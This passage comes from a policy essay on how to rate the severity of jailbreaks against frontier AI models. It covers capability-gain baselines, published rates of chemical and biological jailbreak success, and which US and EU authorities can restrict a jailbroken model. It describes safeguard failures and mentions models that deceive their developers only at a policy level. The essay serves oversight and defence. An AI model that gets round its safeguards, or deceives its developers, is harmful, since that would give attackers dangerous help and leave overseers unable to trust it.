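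On the evening of 12 June, a careful rater who knew about the other models would have rated the capability gain 0 for the cases tested and somewhere between 0 and 3 overall. Reporting that range, along with the test that would narrow it, would be more useful than reporting a single number, which hides the uncertainty. In this case, the test was to try the technique on harder code.

### Where the scales fall short

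The Forum's framework and Anthropic's draft cover only hacking, so they can't rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. Their scope is narrow partly because capability gain is easier to measure in hacking, where testers can give several models the same code and run whatever the models write. In biology, testers would have to compare dangerous instructions that very few people should see, and they often couldn't safely test whether those instructions work. Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to check a rating.

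Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives independent figures for 54 models on the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, the chance is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons. These figures show how often safeguards fail, but a rater would also need to know how much a successful answer would help someone build a weapon.

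Another weakness is that developers can rate jailbreaks of their own models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. A shared scale gives them common terms, but a company can still choose which rival models to compare against and how hard to try to exploit the jailbreak. In June, Anthropic ran the tests and rated the capability gain from Amazon's finding at zero. It was also judging its own model when it later reported that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

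The results may be right, but a rating would be more convincing if a government laboratory or an independent tester repeated the comparison. People who report jailbreaks have the opposite bias, toward high ratings, because a severe finding brings them more money and attention.

A deeper problem is that the moving baseline can lower a jailbreak's rating even as attackers who use it succeed more often. Suppose that in 2026 attackers can break into 10 out of 100 company networks with the best free tools, and 30 with a jailbroken model. By 2028 they can break into 60 with the best free tools and 65 with a jailbroken model. The capability gain has fallen from 20 networks to 5, so the jailbreak gets a lower rating, although attackers who use it now succeed more than twice as often.

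The lower rating correctly reflects what the developer could achieve by fixing the jailbreak, but it does not show that the world has become safer. A series of falling ratings could even mean that the world has become less safe because dangerous abilities are now available to everyone. Raters could make this visible by publishing two numbers, one for the gain over existing tools and one for what an attacker can do in total.

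The choice of baseline is difficult even at a single point in time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common practice. Open-weight models are the obvious comparison. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli report that researchers at Scale AI gave leading models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

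An attacker can therefore often get an answer without jailbreaking anything. But the 44% doesn't show that the answers were as good as those of a jailbroken frontier model, which a capability gain of 0 would require. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the request separately from the model's answer. A rater who did this would notice when a shocking request had produced a useless answer.

A rating also leaves out where people use the model. According to Kumari, Microsoft thinks an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not on the technique alone. The same jailbreak might get a few rude sentences from a shop's chatbot, but a customer database from an agent connected to the shop's records. The Forum rates what a jailbreak makes possible in general, so a business would have to assess its own exposure separately.

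The response to a jailbreak should depend on how quickly the developer can fix it, as well as on its rating. If two jailbreaks are both rated "high", but the developer can block one the same day and doesn't know how to block the other, only the second gives much reason to restrict the model. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by letting raters raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. This makes the level a better guide to urgency but a less consistent measure of danger.

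CNAS recommends matching the strength and speed of the response to the risk. A government could ask the developer to patch the jailbreak, improve its safeguards more generally, limit access to users with verified identities or, at the extreme, cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, the only one of these options that would still help if attackers already had the ability from another source.

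### Who can restrict a model today

The developer can always take its own model offline. Governments have several ways to make it do so, but none of them depends on a jailbreak rating.

| Power or law | Who uses it | What it can do about a jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Stop the developer from giving foreigners access without approval |
| Informal requests | White House | Ask the developer to delay a release |
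| EU AI Act | European Commission | Investigate the model, require safeguards, or have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | State authorities | Make developers publish safety reports or, in Illinois, submit to outside audits |

The Commerce Department acted fastest in June. Its export control powers cover who receives a technology and set no standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions under these powers from the usual rules on public consultation and court review. This suits an emergency but leaves a developer few ways to challenge a mistake.

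Officials can sometimes delay a release without a formal order. WIRED reported in July that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to delay recent releases. A company can refuse such a request, but after the events of June it may not feel free to. Because nobody has to justify a request in writing, the public may never learn the reasons for the delay.

The executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the action against Fable 5, provides for a clearinghouse, which can help the right people learn about a weakness quickly. Deciding whether a model should stay online is a separate task, and when officials in Washington received Amazon's finding, they used export law instead.

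The European Commission has the most explicit power to order a model's withdrawal. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones, to test them against attacks and reduce the risks they find. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

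The Act lets the Commission talk to the developer before requiring any measures, and accept binding commitments in place of those requirements. The dispute over Fable 5 ended similarly, with a new classifier and a list of promises, but only after the model had gone offline. The European procedure gives a developer a better chance to respond to the evidence, but it may be too slow when attackers are already using a jailbreak, and it applies only to the EU market. The Act also does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be before the Commission should act, so a shared severity scale could be useful there too.

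State laws mainly produce information about developers' safety practices. WIRED describes laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to publish safety reports, and one in Illinois that will require third-party auditors to evaluate their safety practices. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But its definition of such incidents mostly covers those that have already hurt someone, or models that deceive their own developers, so a newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has misused probably wouldn't count. Congress had passed no specific safety requirements for AI models by July, when WIRED's article appeared.

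### A standing process or a power to block

CNAS wants a permanent procedure within the US government, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA). When someone reported a jailbreak, the two agencies would:

1. reproduce the attack and try variations of it
2. test it against other companies' models
3. assess its severity on the four axes
4. share the results within the government
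5. authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger.

The second step would have addressed the main weakness of the June decision. Officials could have confirmed that other public models produced the same results without relying on Anthropic's word. Trying variations would have been just as important, because the worry was what else the technique might unlock.

CNAS also proposes monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The balance can change within weeks. In January 2026, testers failed to find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. A month later, the UK institute developed a stronger automated attack that needs no access to a model's internal workings.

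One risk of the proposal is that the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, could have a reason to leave a useful jailbreak unrepaired. Authority over disclosure could also let the government suppress an embarrassing finding. Deadlines for repair and publication would reduce both risks. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have a smaller conflict of interest but probably less access to classified information about attackers.

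CNAS's process is meant to inform the government's decisions and wouldn't create a new legal power. If CAISI rated a jailbreak critical and the developer refused to act, officials would again have to rely on export controls and informal pressure.

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a legal process based on technical facts. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would partly do this. It would prohibit developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers wouldn't have to pass the tests, so a developer could meet the requirement even if testers had jailbroken its model. The bill lapses if Congress hasn't passed it by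 January 2027. Another proposal, to have NIST write rules for reporting AI flaws, would give the government more reports but no new way to restrict a model.

A law that let officials block a model over a jailbreak would have to specify what evidence they need. Requiring a full assessment first would be fair to the developer, but the testing could take days, and attackers might use the jailbreak in the meantime. Letting officials act on a phone call would repeat the mistakes of June. A compromise would be a temporary order that covers only the affected function where possible and expires after a few days unless testers reproduce the jailbreak and show a substantial capability gain. Under that rule, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 on 12 June, but to keep the model offline until July it would have needed evidence that the technique unlocked something other public models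 couldn't do.
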